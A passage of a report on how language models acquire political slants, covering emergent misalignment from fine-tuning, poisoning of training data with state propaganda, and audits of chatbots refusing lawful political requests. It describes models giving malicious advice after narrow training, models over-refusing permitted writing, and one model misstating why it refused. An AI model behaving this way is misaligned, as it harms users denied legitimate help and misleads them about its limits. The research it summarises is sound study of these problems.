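The spread from economics to criminal justice is useful to someone who wants a consistently partisan model, but the effects of training can also spread in ways nobody intended. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes led it to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on sets of 6,000 examples of bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

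According to the OpenAI researchers, pretraining teaches a model many characters, and training on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it, so that character's other habits appear too. They found an internal feature they call the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed those answers. Vetter and colleagues got similar results in open-weight models, where steering a single feature raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 62%.

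The effect varies widely. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), the original insecure-code recipe made 6.6% of a Qwen 2.5 coding model's coherent answers misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the rate for Llama 3.3 70B from zero to 40.7%. The tests differ, so these rates are not directly comparable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment also varies from one question to another.

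Political training can have similar effects even when the examples contain no bad advice. The economics answers that Graham and colleagues used for training were factually defensible, but the free-market version expressed extreme views in 28% of its answers to open questions about what it thought of particular groups, compared with none for the original model. A version trained on the tastes of a conservative country-music fan did so in 51%. Graham and colleagues suspect that the model infers what kind of person would give the training answers and then responds as that person would. A party that wants a model to answer like a respectable free-market economist may get one that also expresses extreme views about minorities, which would embarrass the party and reveal the edit.

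It is hard to predict how training a model to hold one preference will affect its other views. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen 2.5 32B to prefer coastal teams and another to prefer southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Neither showed a clear overall political lean. Both occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, though the original model almost always gave it 9.

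General ability declined less. GPT-4.1 scored 94.6% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and all but one of the versions that Graham and colleagues trained scored within one percentage point of that. The exception, which was trained on pseudoscience about food safety, scored 16.2 points lower. A customer who tested only a model's mathematics would therefore probably miss a political edit.

### How long a trained stance lasts

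Fine-tuning can remove a stance about as easily as it installs one. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took the version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Retraining on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. If political stances behave the same way, later training on unrelated material could stop a stance from spreading to other subjects while leaving much of it intact on the original subject.

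Neutral data also weakens a stance when a developer mixes it in from the start. Graham and colleagues combined their economics examples with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data. The left-wing version kept about half its shift and still differed from the original model on all ten other subjects, but the free-market version differed on only two. Companies that adapt a model usually add their own data, so an installed stance may weaken even if no one tries to remove it.

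The table compares the methods. The costs leave out staff time and the expense of running a chatbot for the public.

| Method | Data | Cost | Depth | Durability | Visibility to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on partisan text | 50 to 11,000 examples | From minutes on one GPU to about $1,000 per model | Changes the weights and often spreads to other subjects | Travels with every copy, but later training can weaken or reverse it | Shows only in the answers, sometimes as unexpected extremism |
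| Preference optimisation | 2,300 to 2,800 pairs | One GPU, plus a larger model to write the pairs | Changes the weights and gives more fluent answers than raw posts | Same as fine-tuning | Shows only in the answers |
| Written charter | A few pages of principles and a model to apply them | Mainly the computing to generate and label pairs | Changes the weights, but depends on how the labelling model reads the charter | Same as fine-tuning, and easy to redo after a change of policy | Users can read the charter if the developer publishes it |
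| Synthetic documents | Many generated texts that assume the same claim | Mainly the computing to write them and train on them | Aims at background knowledge, with uncertain effects on answers | Travels with every copy, but later training can change it | Shows only in the answers |
| Steering vector | 552 short prompts or 190,491 tweets to find the direction | No retraining, but requires access to activations | Changes internal activity, with uneven control across issues | Lasts while the operator applies it | Hidden, though it can cause invented quotations or garbled text |
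| System prompt | A few sentences or sample answers | Almost nothing | Leaves the weights unchanged and is unreliable beyond its subject | Ends when the operator removes it | Usually hidden, unless the operator publishes it or it leaks |

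## How state media in training data shapes models that no government controls

Fine-tuning, steering and system prompts all require access to a model's weights or to the service that runs it. A government that controls its country's press can influence a model without either. State newspapers and websites publish the official account in large quantities, usually without a paywall, while censors remove much of the criticism. Web crawlers copy these pages along with the rest of the public web, and developers use the copies for pretraining. A model that learns to predict the text also learns its phrasing and slant, even if nobody in the government had language models in mind.

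*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports six studies of whether state media in training data shapes models. Five concern China and the sixth compares 37 countries. The researchers acknowledge that each result has other possible explanations, and they base their conclusion on how well the six fit together.

### Chinese state text in an open training set

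Commercial developers rarely disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues first searched CulturaX, an open dataset built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for text from 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They call both sources state-coordinated media. They counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles that human readers generally suspected copying.

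About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of CulturaX. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. The matches outnumbered pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1, but that ratio counts copies of state text anywhere on the web and only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers searched for copies of Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

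Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded official outlets would still collect most of the text.

The second study looked for signs that commercial models had trained on the same material. Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first half of each phrase and checked whether it produced a close copy of the rest. Five OpenAI and Anthropic models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases common elsewhere on the Chinese web. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the comparison phrases, so the models had probably seen the wording in training rather than guessed it from the formulaic style of official language. This does not establish that the wording changed the models' answers.

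### Training a model on scripted news

Waight and colleagues tested that directly in the third study by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, a second on unscripted articles from state-controlled media about similar topics, and a third on Chinese web pages without the state-coordinated text. They then gave every copy the same English-language fine-tuning so that it could answer questions. They asked each copy 144 questions about China and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of a Llama model that had received only the fine-tuning.

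After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted news or web pages moved it in the same direction, but less. After 64,000 documents, the copy trained on web pages still answered, like the original model, that China is an autocracy. The copy trained on unscripted news denied this and described the system as a hybrid, while the copy trained on scripted news called China a democracy that "fully reflects people's democracy". The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some characters with Chinese.

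This is the only one of the six studies that can show state media causing a slant, because the copies differed only in their training documents. It also suggests that documents alone can shift a model's answers, although Agiza and colleagues had found raw partisan posts inefficient for this. The effect on a commercial model is probably smaller, because text has more influence late in training, and here the Chinese articles came after the rest of the pretraining, in a model with little other Chinese text to outweigh them. Waight and colleagues call the result a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

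### The same question in two scripts or languages

Outsiders cannot change the data used to pretrain ChatGPT or Claude, so the next two studies compared answers in different languages. A model relies more on its Chinese training data when asked a question in Chinese. If state media has influenced that data, the model's answer should be more favorable to the Chinese government than its answer to the same question in English.

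Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to 70 questions about China. The researchers first translated the answers so that the assistants could not tell which language each came from. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other subjects. When a language model was the judge, the figure was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from WildChat and two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

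These audits show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not why. People who write in Chinese may write more favorably about China for reasons other than state control, and a developer's safety training may work differently in each language.

*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) compares models' answers in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, which avoids differences caused by translating between languages. Mainland China mostly uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use Traditional ones. The study asked seven Western models about more than 1,100 sensitive subjects, including keywords that trigger censorship in China and the names of political prisoners, and used 491 ordinary nouns as a control. In one example, when asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT described their language and festivals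 and briefly mentioned tension with Han people. When asked in Traditional characters, it described camps, surveillance and genocide.

Every model showed a difference on at least one of four measures, but the results often differed between measures. When prompted in Chinese, four of the seven models gave significantly less opinionated answers in Simplified characters. A classifier trained on a mainland encyclopedia and Chinese Wikipedia labeled more of the answers in Simplified characters as resembling censored text for four models, though not the same four. Only GPT-4o showed a difference on all four measures.

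The refusals are the weakest part of this evidence. Ahmed and colleagues treated a significant difference in either direction as potential evidence of bias, but in total the models refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified ones (7,850 times), a pattern that is hard to attribute to mainland censorship.

### From China to 37 countries

If media control causes the gap between languages, the gap should be largest where the press is least free. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so that one government's media could dominate the text in that language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, in English and in the local language.

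The less free a country's press, the more often models gave the friendlier answer in that country's own language. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or the local-language answer was slightly less favourable. The trend did not extend to questions about the United States or China, so these languages do not simply make models more positive about everything. This is only a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, including how much text their citizens put online and how many of them genuinely support the government.

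The models in the paper were old by the time it appeared. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers for the political science site Good Authority, describes rerunning the analyses on newer models, including GPT-5.5, and finding the same pattern after two years of model development. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89. The newer models also completed phrases from state media much more often than the older ones had.

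### How much state media the crawls contain

Li, Haider and colleagues (October 2026) extended the search for state media beyond China in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They searched FineWeb, a family of open pretraining datasets, and extracted every page from the outlets listed in the State Media Monitor database. The resulting WorldStateMedia dataset has 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages, or about 58 million without duplicates. It includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets under government editorial control.

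In the English-language crawls, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. State media as a whole, controlled and independent, remained a small part of the crawls, falling from 0.36% to 0.19% of all pages over the same period. The controlled share was about 60% in mid-2024 and then jumped, mainly because independent outlets began to block crawlers. The figures also depend on how the database classifies outlets. In 2025 it moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

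State media makes up far more of the web in some smaller languages, including 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. In Uyghur and Belarusian, nearly 60% of those state media pages come from controlled outlets. State media accounts for only 0.2% of Chinese pages, well below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The two studies used different datasets and methods. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues counted copies of the wording wherever they appeared. We would expect such a gap if most state text reaches the training data through other websites.

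State media can also influence a chatbot after training. Many chatbots use retrieval, which means they search for documents relevant to a user's question and base their answers on what they find. Li and colleagues asked four models from 2024 which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and supplied articles from the claimants' state media. The articles moved answers towards the publishing country's claims, and English-language articles aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect. When the models received articles from all the claimants, their answers became more consistent across languages but agreed least with Wikipedia, the researchers' measure of accuracy.

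### Refusals to criticise authoritarian leaders

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, found in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) that American models often decline to criticise authoritarian leaders. Mia Osmonbekov linked this finding to the Nature paper in an August 2026 article for Fortune.

The Board asked ten models, two of them from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. All the requests were in English and came from Australia. The models refused 34% of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which enforce laws against criticising the authorities. They refused 14% of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which do not enforce such laws.

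Refusal rates differed widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests about the restrictive countries and 16% of those about the permissive ones, while Grok 4 Fast refused none. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump but none of the five against Xi Jinping. In one refusal, it claimed that it could not write such a flyer about any political leader.

An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), attributes the refusals to training data and safety mechanisms, but the Board states that it cannot determine the cause.

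Some of its results suggest that state media is not the whole explanation. Taiwan protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, so some models may avoid subjects that are sensitive in Beijing, or contested in general, whatever the local law. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of the permissive countries than those of the restrictive ones. They were less likely to endorse protests in the restrictive countries, but often because protesters there would face danger. A developer who trained a model to avoid putting people at risk could produce similar refusals without any state media in the data.

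### Text published for models to find

Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments tried to influence models in the past. The slant they measured seems to be a by-product of propaganda written for people. Publishing text so that AI systems will collect it is a different practice, which the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, called "LLM grooming" in February 2025.

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their answers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network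 flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They object that NewsGuard did not publish its full list of questions, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and did not separate answers that repeated a false claim from those that flagged it as disinformation. They asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin claims and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, in response to narrow questions that mainstream outlets had not covered. They conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because of "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little.

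Alyukov and colleagues' test is more transparent than NewsGuard's, but it covers only 13 questions on a single day. Finding data voids also does not rule out grooming, since a network that publishes millions of articles will be most visible on topics nobody else has covered. Neither test shows whether Pravda text has changed any model's weights, because the chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested could search the web, and NewsGuard described the network as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve.

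The text can reach sites that crawlers copy. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents links to the network in Wikipedia's sources and in the notes X users add to posts. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) warns that outsiders could also plant text on other people's websites to try to get it into a training set.

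### Filtering propaganda out

A developer can remove such text before training, as the Latvian company Tilde did for TildeOpen, an open-weight model that covers 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) explain in *TildeOpen LLM* that they first excluded sites on blacklists of domains linked to propaganda and disinformation. The remaining Russian text included anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda. They then used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by which words tend to occur together. They deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

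Their doubts about blacklists seem justified. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, tested ways of detecting Russian propaganda in search results. A blocklist of known outlets missed most documents that supported propaganda claims, because many were on mainstream sites. The best language model, which judged each document's content, did better, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 1 means finding every such document with no false alarms. Smaller models often mistook an article about a propaganda claim for one that endorsed it.

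Tilde's filter has a similar weakness because it selects documents by subject. A report on the invasion of Ukraine by an exiled Russian journalist, or an essay by a gay Russian writer, could be grouped with the propaganda and removed with it. The model would then learn less about how the Kremlin's opponents describe these subjects in Russian, and might rely on writing about them in other languages.

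Tilde's decision that these four subjects were too contaminated to keep was therefore political as well as technical. Governments make such judgements too. China's technical standard for generative AI, for example, limits the sources developers may train on. But a developer who filters nothing still accepts a selection made by others, because what a web crawl collects depends on which governments censor their press and which publishers block crawlers. Tilde at least disclosed which subjects it removed and roughly how much text it lost, so a Russian-speaking user can object to specific removals, which they couldn't do if the company had kept its training data secret.

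## How governments made search engines and social media enforce political limits

Many of the censors who remove criticism from the Chinese web work for private companies, and their deletions affect what a crawler finds there. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, reported that a single site could employ up to 1,000 censors, because the government could fine or close a site that didn't follow its guidelines. Governments delegated enforcement in this way long before chatbots existed, and researchers have measured it closely enough to check whether chatbots follow the same pattern.

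### Vague rules and liable companies

Under delegated enforcement, the state forbids broad categories of content, holds each company responsible for what it carries, and leaves the company to work out the details. *Missing Links*, a 2023 report by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, collects the Chinese prohibitions. A 1997 regulation forbids "injuring the reputation of state organs". Rules from 2020 ban "damaging the reputation or interests of the state" and require producers to resist "indecency, vulgarity, and kitsch". These phrases are too vague for a company to know from them whether it may carry a joke about a minister.

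A company has good reason to guess cautiously. Every website operating from China needs a licence, as Zhang and Sastry note in *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025), and the authorities can revoke it. The authorities also publicly name offenders. An official list for 2021 put the microblogging site Weibo first, with 53 million reports of prohibited content.

Such a company tends to remove too much because leaving up a forbidden post harms it more than removing a permitted one. Suppose the harm to the company averages 100 in the first case, from fines and trouble with regulators, and 1 in the second, from annoyed users. If p is the probability that a post is forbidden, removing it has the lower expected harm whenever 100p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 1%. Vaguer rules raise p for ordinary posts, so the company removes more of them even if the penalties stay the same.

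*Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014) found that privately owned sites held back fewer posts for review before publication than government-run sites did. A private site can lose users by annoying them, and the state seldom shuts one down, whereas a government employee who lets a protest spread could immediately lose their job.

To learn how sites comply, the three researchers set up a discussion forum inside China, which they never opened to the public. The software didn't filter posts by default, but it could hold or delete them by keyword, author, internet address or time of day. The supplier's support staff readily explained how to satisfy the authorities and recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From that ratio, King and colleagues estimated that companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors nationwide. They concluded that the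 government lets companies choose their own methods partly to encourage competition in censorship technology, and that uncertainty about the limits may itself be a means of control, because people are more cautious when they don't know exactly what is forbidden.

### Google, Bing and Yandex

Google opened a censored Chinese search engine, Google.cn, in January 2006. Clive Thompson reported in The New York Times Magazine that year that the government gave the company no list of sites to hide. Google's engineers placed a computer in China, had it try one foreign site after another, and blacklisted the ones that the national firewall blocked. Google.cn told users when it had left results out. In January 2010, after hackers had targeted the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists, Google announced that it would stop censoring, and in March it redirected the site to its uncensored service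 in Hong Kong. Google lost most of its Chinese business, and China blocked its services altogether in 2014.

Google later considered returning to China. In August 2018 The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, a Google project to build a search app that would comply with Chinese censorship. Joseph Cox wrote in Vice that the plan drew wide criticism inside and outside Google. In July 2019 a Google executive told a US Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

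Microsoft kept Bing running in China. In 2023, Citizen Lab compared Bing's Chinese search results with those of seven Chinese-run platforms. To tell censored searches on Bing from ones that had no results, the researchers searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or the phrase they were testing. Millions of pages contain "microsoft", so an empty result meant that the phrase had triggered a censorship rule. They found more than 60,000 rules across the eight platforms. Some blocked all results, while others allowed only results from approved sites. Baidu, Bing's main Chinese competitor, had more rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more searches.

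Microsoft told Fox News that it had not yet been able to fully analyse the findings. In June 2024, Rest of World reported that Citizen Lab had also found that Bing's translation service returned no translation at all if the text mentioned Xi Jinping, and that it censored more than its leading Chinese rivals. This may be because a foreign company has fewer contacts among regulators and so is less able to judge which lapses they would forgive. In 2022, Citizen Lab found that Bing also applied some of its Chinese political censorship to the search suggestions it showed users in North America.

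Russia achieved much the same result by controlling a company's sources. A law passed in June 2016, which took effect in January 2017, made any news aggregator with more than a million daily visitors liable for the truth of the publicly significant information it displayed. Aggregators were exempt when they reproduced the words of a media outlet registered with the state. Yandex, which ran Russia's most popular search engine and a widely read news page, could not check thousands of stories a day, so it built its headlines from registered outlets and still ranked them automatically. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia blocked or closed most independent media, and the headlines largely repeated the official account of the war. Yandex sold the news service to VK, a company with close ties to the state, in September 2022.

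### What Chinese censors removed

Written prohibitions are a poor guide to what companies delete. For their 2013 study, King and colleagues downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese sites during the first half of 2011, before censors could remove them, then checked repeatedly to see which had been deleted. The posts covered 85 topics, from the artist and dissident Ai Weiwei to a video game. Censors removed about 13% of all posts.

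The researchers looked for sudden bursts of discussion, found 87, and identified the event behind each. They then compared the share of posts that censors removed during the bursts with the share removed at other times. When the event involved collective action, such as a protest or people known for organising protests, the share was an average of 27 percentage points higher during the burst. It was 1 point lower for news about government policy and 4 points lower for other news. Censors also removed much of the pornography and criticism of censorship, but harsh criticism of leaders and policies did not make removal more likely. One of the most heavily censored events was a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province, which had nothing to do with the state and followed a rumour after the Fukushima nuclear accident that iodised salt protects against radiation.

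A study of published posts misses those that a site holds back before publication. In 2013, the same researchers therefore wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 sites. Some posts were about protests and similar events, and others were about policies. Within each group, half supported the government and half opposed it, and the researchers randomly assigned posts to accounts. Writing about a protest or similar event raised the probability of censorship by 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether a post supported or opposed the government made no consistent difference, even when it named leaders.

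This precision came mainly from human censors, who usually decided within a day or so. Automatic checks held back 40% of the submissions, and 63% of those never appeared, but the checks added little precision because their keywords caught supportive posts slightly more often than critical ones.

King and colleagues think the censors tolerated criticism because leaders can learn from complaints which local officials are corrupt or incompetent. The censors were more lenient towards criticism than the written rules, which forbade harming the reputation of state bodies. They were much harsher on posts about protests and removed those that supported the government along with those that opposed it, probably because it is easier to recognise an event than to judge the likely effect of each post. The evidence dates from 2011 and 2013, and it can't capture what people decided not to write. The researchers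 also don't know whether anyone in the government designed the pattern or it emerged from many separate decisions.

### Fear, friction and flooding

This kind of censorship leaves gaps, since a determined reader in China can use a virtual private network (VPN) to reach a blocked site. Roberts (2018), in *Censored*, argues that the gaps do the government little harm because most people will not go to the trouble. She divides censorship methods into fear (threatening punishment), friction (making information slower or more expensive to reach), and flooding (burying it under other material).

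Censorship has to be visible to deter people through fear, but that visibility can backfire. Roberts paired similar social media users who had written similar posts, only one of which censors had removed. The users who lost a post were more likely to keep writing about the subject and to complain about censorship. In an experiment, people who encountered a simulated block page while reading became more likely to look for other articles on the topic. The government therefore reserves threats mainly for journalists, activists and other people with large audiences.

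Some evidence on friction comes from weekends, when fewer moderators work and posts stay up longer. Roberts found that discussion of sensitive events lasted longer when the events fell on a weekend. In 2014, when mainland China blocked Twitter but Hong Kong did not, about 1.7% of internet users in Hong Kong posted on it each day, compared with 0.2% in mainland China. In a 2015 survey of Chinese city dwellers, only 5% had ever got around the firewall. Most of the others said they did not know how or had no reason to, and few mentioned fear. Friction works less well in a crisis, when people want news badly enough to search for it.

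To study flooding, Roberts searched online newspapers for near-identical stories and matched them with leaked propaganda instructions. Coordinated stories were most common at sensitive times. Leaked emails from a local propaganda office showed that paid commenters tried to prevent arguments more than to win them, sometimes by posting about unrelated subjects.

A chatbot's refusal is a form of friction, since the user can ask elsewhere but may not bother. The refusal is also visible. If people react to it as they reacted to the block page, a developer who wants to avoid attention would do better with an evasive answer.

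### The same requests in China, abroad and in invented towns

China's generative AI rules put chatbot developers in a similar position to these platforms. Pan and Xu (2026) found that Chinese models refuse political questions more often than other models do, but a high refusal rate could just reflect general caution. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply the same limits that Chinese censors did.

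They wrote 216 lawful, non-violent requests from an "ordinary citizen" about 18 policies, such as pension reform. Half asked for help organising other people, for example in a petition or a peaceful protest, and half asked for help with something the citizen would write alone, such as an opinion piece. Half of the requests supported the government's policy and half opposed it. Each request came in three versions that differed only in whether they were set in Chinese cities, the cities of a foreign democracy or invented towns. The table gives the share of English-language requests that the ten models refused.

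| Models | Set in China | Set abroad | Invented towns | Organising others | Writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four US (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small open-weight (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

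The Chinese models refused requests about 62 percentage points more often when they were set in China rather than in a foreign country. Asking for help to organise others raised refusals by 27 points, and opposing the government raised them by 15. The models refused even requests to rally people in support of the government 53.7% of the time, compared with 23.6% for supportive writing. Organising raised refusals by only 8 points for non-political events such as a charity book drive, so organising as such was not the main trigger.

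This resembles what King and colleagues found on social media, but the models block criticism much more often. The Chinese models refused 42% of requests for critical writing that involved no organising. They refused 86.1% of requests about China, half of which involved only writing, so they refused at least 72% of those writing requests, even if they refused every request to organise. By the same arithmetic, the refusal rate for organising exceeded the rate for writing by at most 28 points for China and by an average of at least 27 points in the other settings. The gap was therefore not clearly larger for China than elsewhere, although the models refused so many requests about China that it could hardly have been larger.

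The effect also varied by company. Organising raised the refusal rate by 49 percentage points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi. DeepSeek showed no such increase (−2 points), although it refused 90.3% of requests about China and only 11.1% of those about foreign countries.

When Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of answering them, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled critical writing as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time, so an inability to tell criticism from mobilisation does not explain the breadth of the refusals. Doubao refused even to classify most of the requests about organising in China. Developers who face penalties when their models answer too much may have made them refuse more than necessary, as in the calculation about posts above. The researchers consider this possible, but they cannot rule out side effects of ordinary safety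 training or the influence of the training data.

For requests in Chinese, the effect of organising was about the same, at nearly 30 points, but the gap between China and foreign countries shrank to about 20 points, partly because the models evaded more often. Evasive or heavily qualified answers made up 23% of their replies to political requests in Chinese and 2% in English. When the researchers counted these answers as failures to help, the gap grew to about 32 points. An audit that counts only open refusals would therefore miss much of the restriction in Chinese.

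Liu and colleagues caution that comparing models by country does not isolate the effect of regulation, because companies in different countries also differ in their training data, model designs and safety methods. Their own comparison, which matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 similarly harmful non-political ones, was inconclusive. The difference in refusals between Chinese and US models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests, but about a quarter of all possible ways of assigning the country labels to the models gave a result at least as large. The 18.4-point difference also disappeared when they excluded GPT-4o and Gemini.

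The US models refused 22.9% of requests about China and none about foreign democracies, though Chinese law doesn't govern their services abroad. Concern for the user's safety could explain some of these refusals, as with the protest flyers in the Oversight Board's test. It explains the Chinese models' refusals less convincingly, because they must have refused at least 44% of requests for writing that supported the Chinese government's own policies. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that these models treat Chinese politics as a special case, but much weaker evidence that the law made them do so.

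### Russian chatbots on Russian politicians

Russian models show a similar focus on domestic politics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) analysed 156,486 replies from 14 models that were asked, in up to six languages, to "Tell me about" one of 2,371 political figures. GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Their refusal rates were also very high when the request was in Russian.

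Both often gave the same stock reply to different questions, which suggests that separate software had replaced the model's answer. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of the former US president, YandexGPT did not compose an answer but replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search engine.

A chatbot's refusal to discuss politicians from its home country does not prove state pressure. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries, presumably because Google wanted to avoid controversy. Baidu's chatbot did not refuse especially often when asked about Chinese figures. Some refusals probably occurred because the model lacked information about the person.

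### Where chatbots differ from platforms

King and colleagues could measure censorship because posts were public before they disappeared, but only the user and the company see an AI model's refusal. Outsiders can count refusals only by sending their own questions, so they miss refusals on subjects they didn't think to ask about. Liu and colleagues add that the limits now apply to private tasks such as drafting and translating, which the moderation of published posts did not affect.

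Governments may also lose information and flexibility when they censor through chatbots. The complaints they tolerate on social media show them which officials are causing anger. When a chatbot refuses to help write such a complaint, other citizens do not see it, and neither does the leadership unless the company passes the question on. Human censors could also adjust to an event within a day, whereas a model trained months earlier needs a new filter or prompt.

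People outside a country are less protected from its restrictions with AI models than they were with search engines. Google could run one service under Chinese rules and another from Hong Kong, and Microsoft could correct Bing when its restrictions spilled over into North America. But a company can't remove a restriction from the weights of a model that others have already downloaded. The small open-weight models in the table also refused more requests about China than about other countries, although the experiment does not show whether Chinese regulation contributed.

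The most important difference between these platforms and a chatbot is that a chatbot writes its own text instead of deciding whether to carry other people's. Yandex could display the official account of the war only after registered outlets had supplied it. A chatbot can write that account itself in reply to a user's exact question, without anyone having to hide a critical article or delete a post.

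## China's rules: from core socialist values to a test a model must pass

In July 2023, seven central government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August. Article 9 makes a company that offers a chatbot responsible, as the producer, for the text the chatbot writes. Like the older rules for websites, the Measures leave enforcement to companies. Technical standards have since added a written test with pass marks, including a limit on how often a model may refuse to answer.

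### The Interim Measures

Article 4 requires generative AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The Communist Party's list, which dates from 2012, has twelve entries: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. It would be hard to grade a chatbot's answer for harmony, and the Measures do not require anyone to try. Instead, the same clause prohibits certain content:

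- incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system
- threats to national security and harm to the nation's image
- separatism and threats to national unity or social stability
- terrorism and extremism
- ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity
- false and harmful information

Under the later standards, a model counts as upholding the values if it avoids such content. The party's list includes democracy and freedom, but the test doesn't measure either.

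Article 14 requires a company whose model produces illegal content to stop the output, report it, and correct the model through "model optimization training" (the translation's term). Chinese law therefore requires companies to retrain a model to change its political answers, at least when those answers are illegal.

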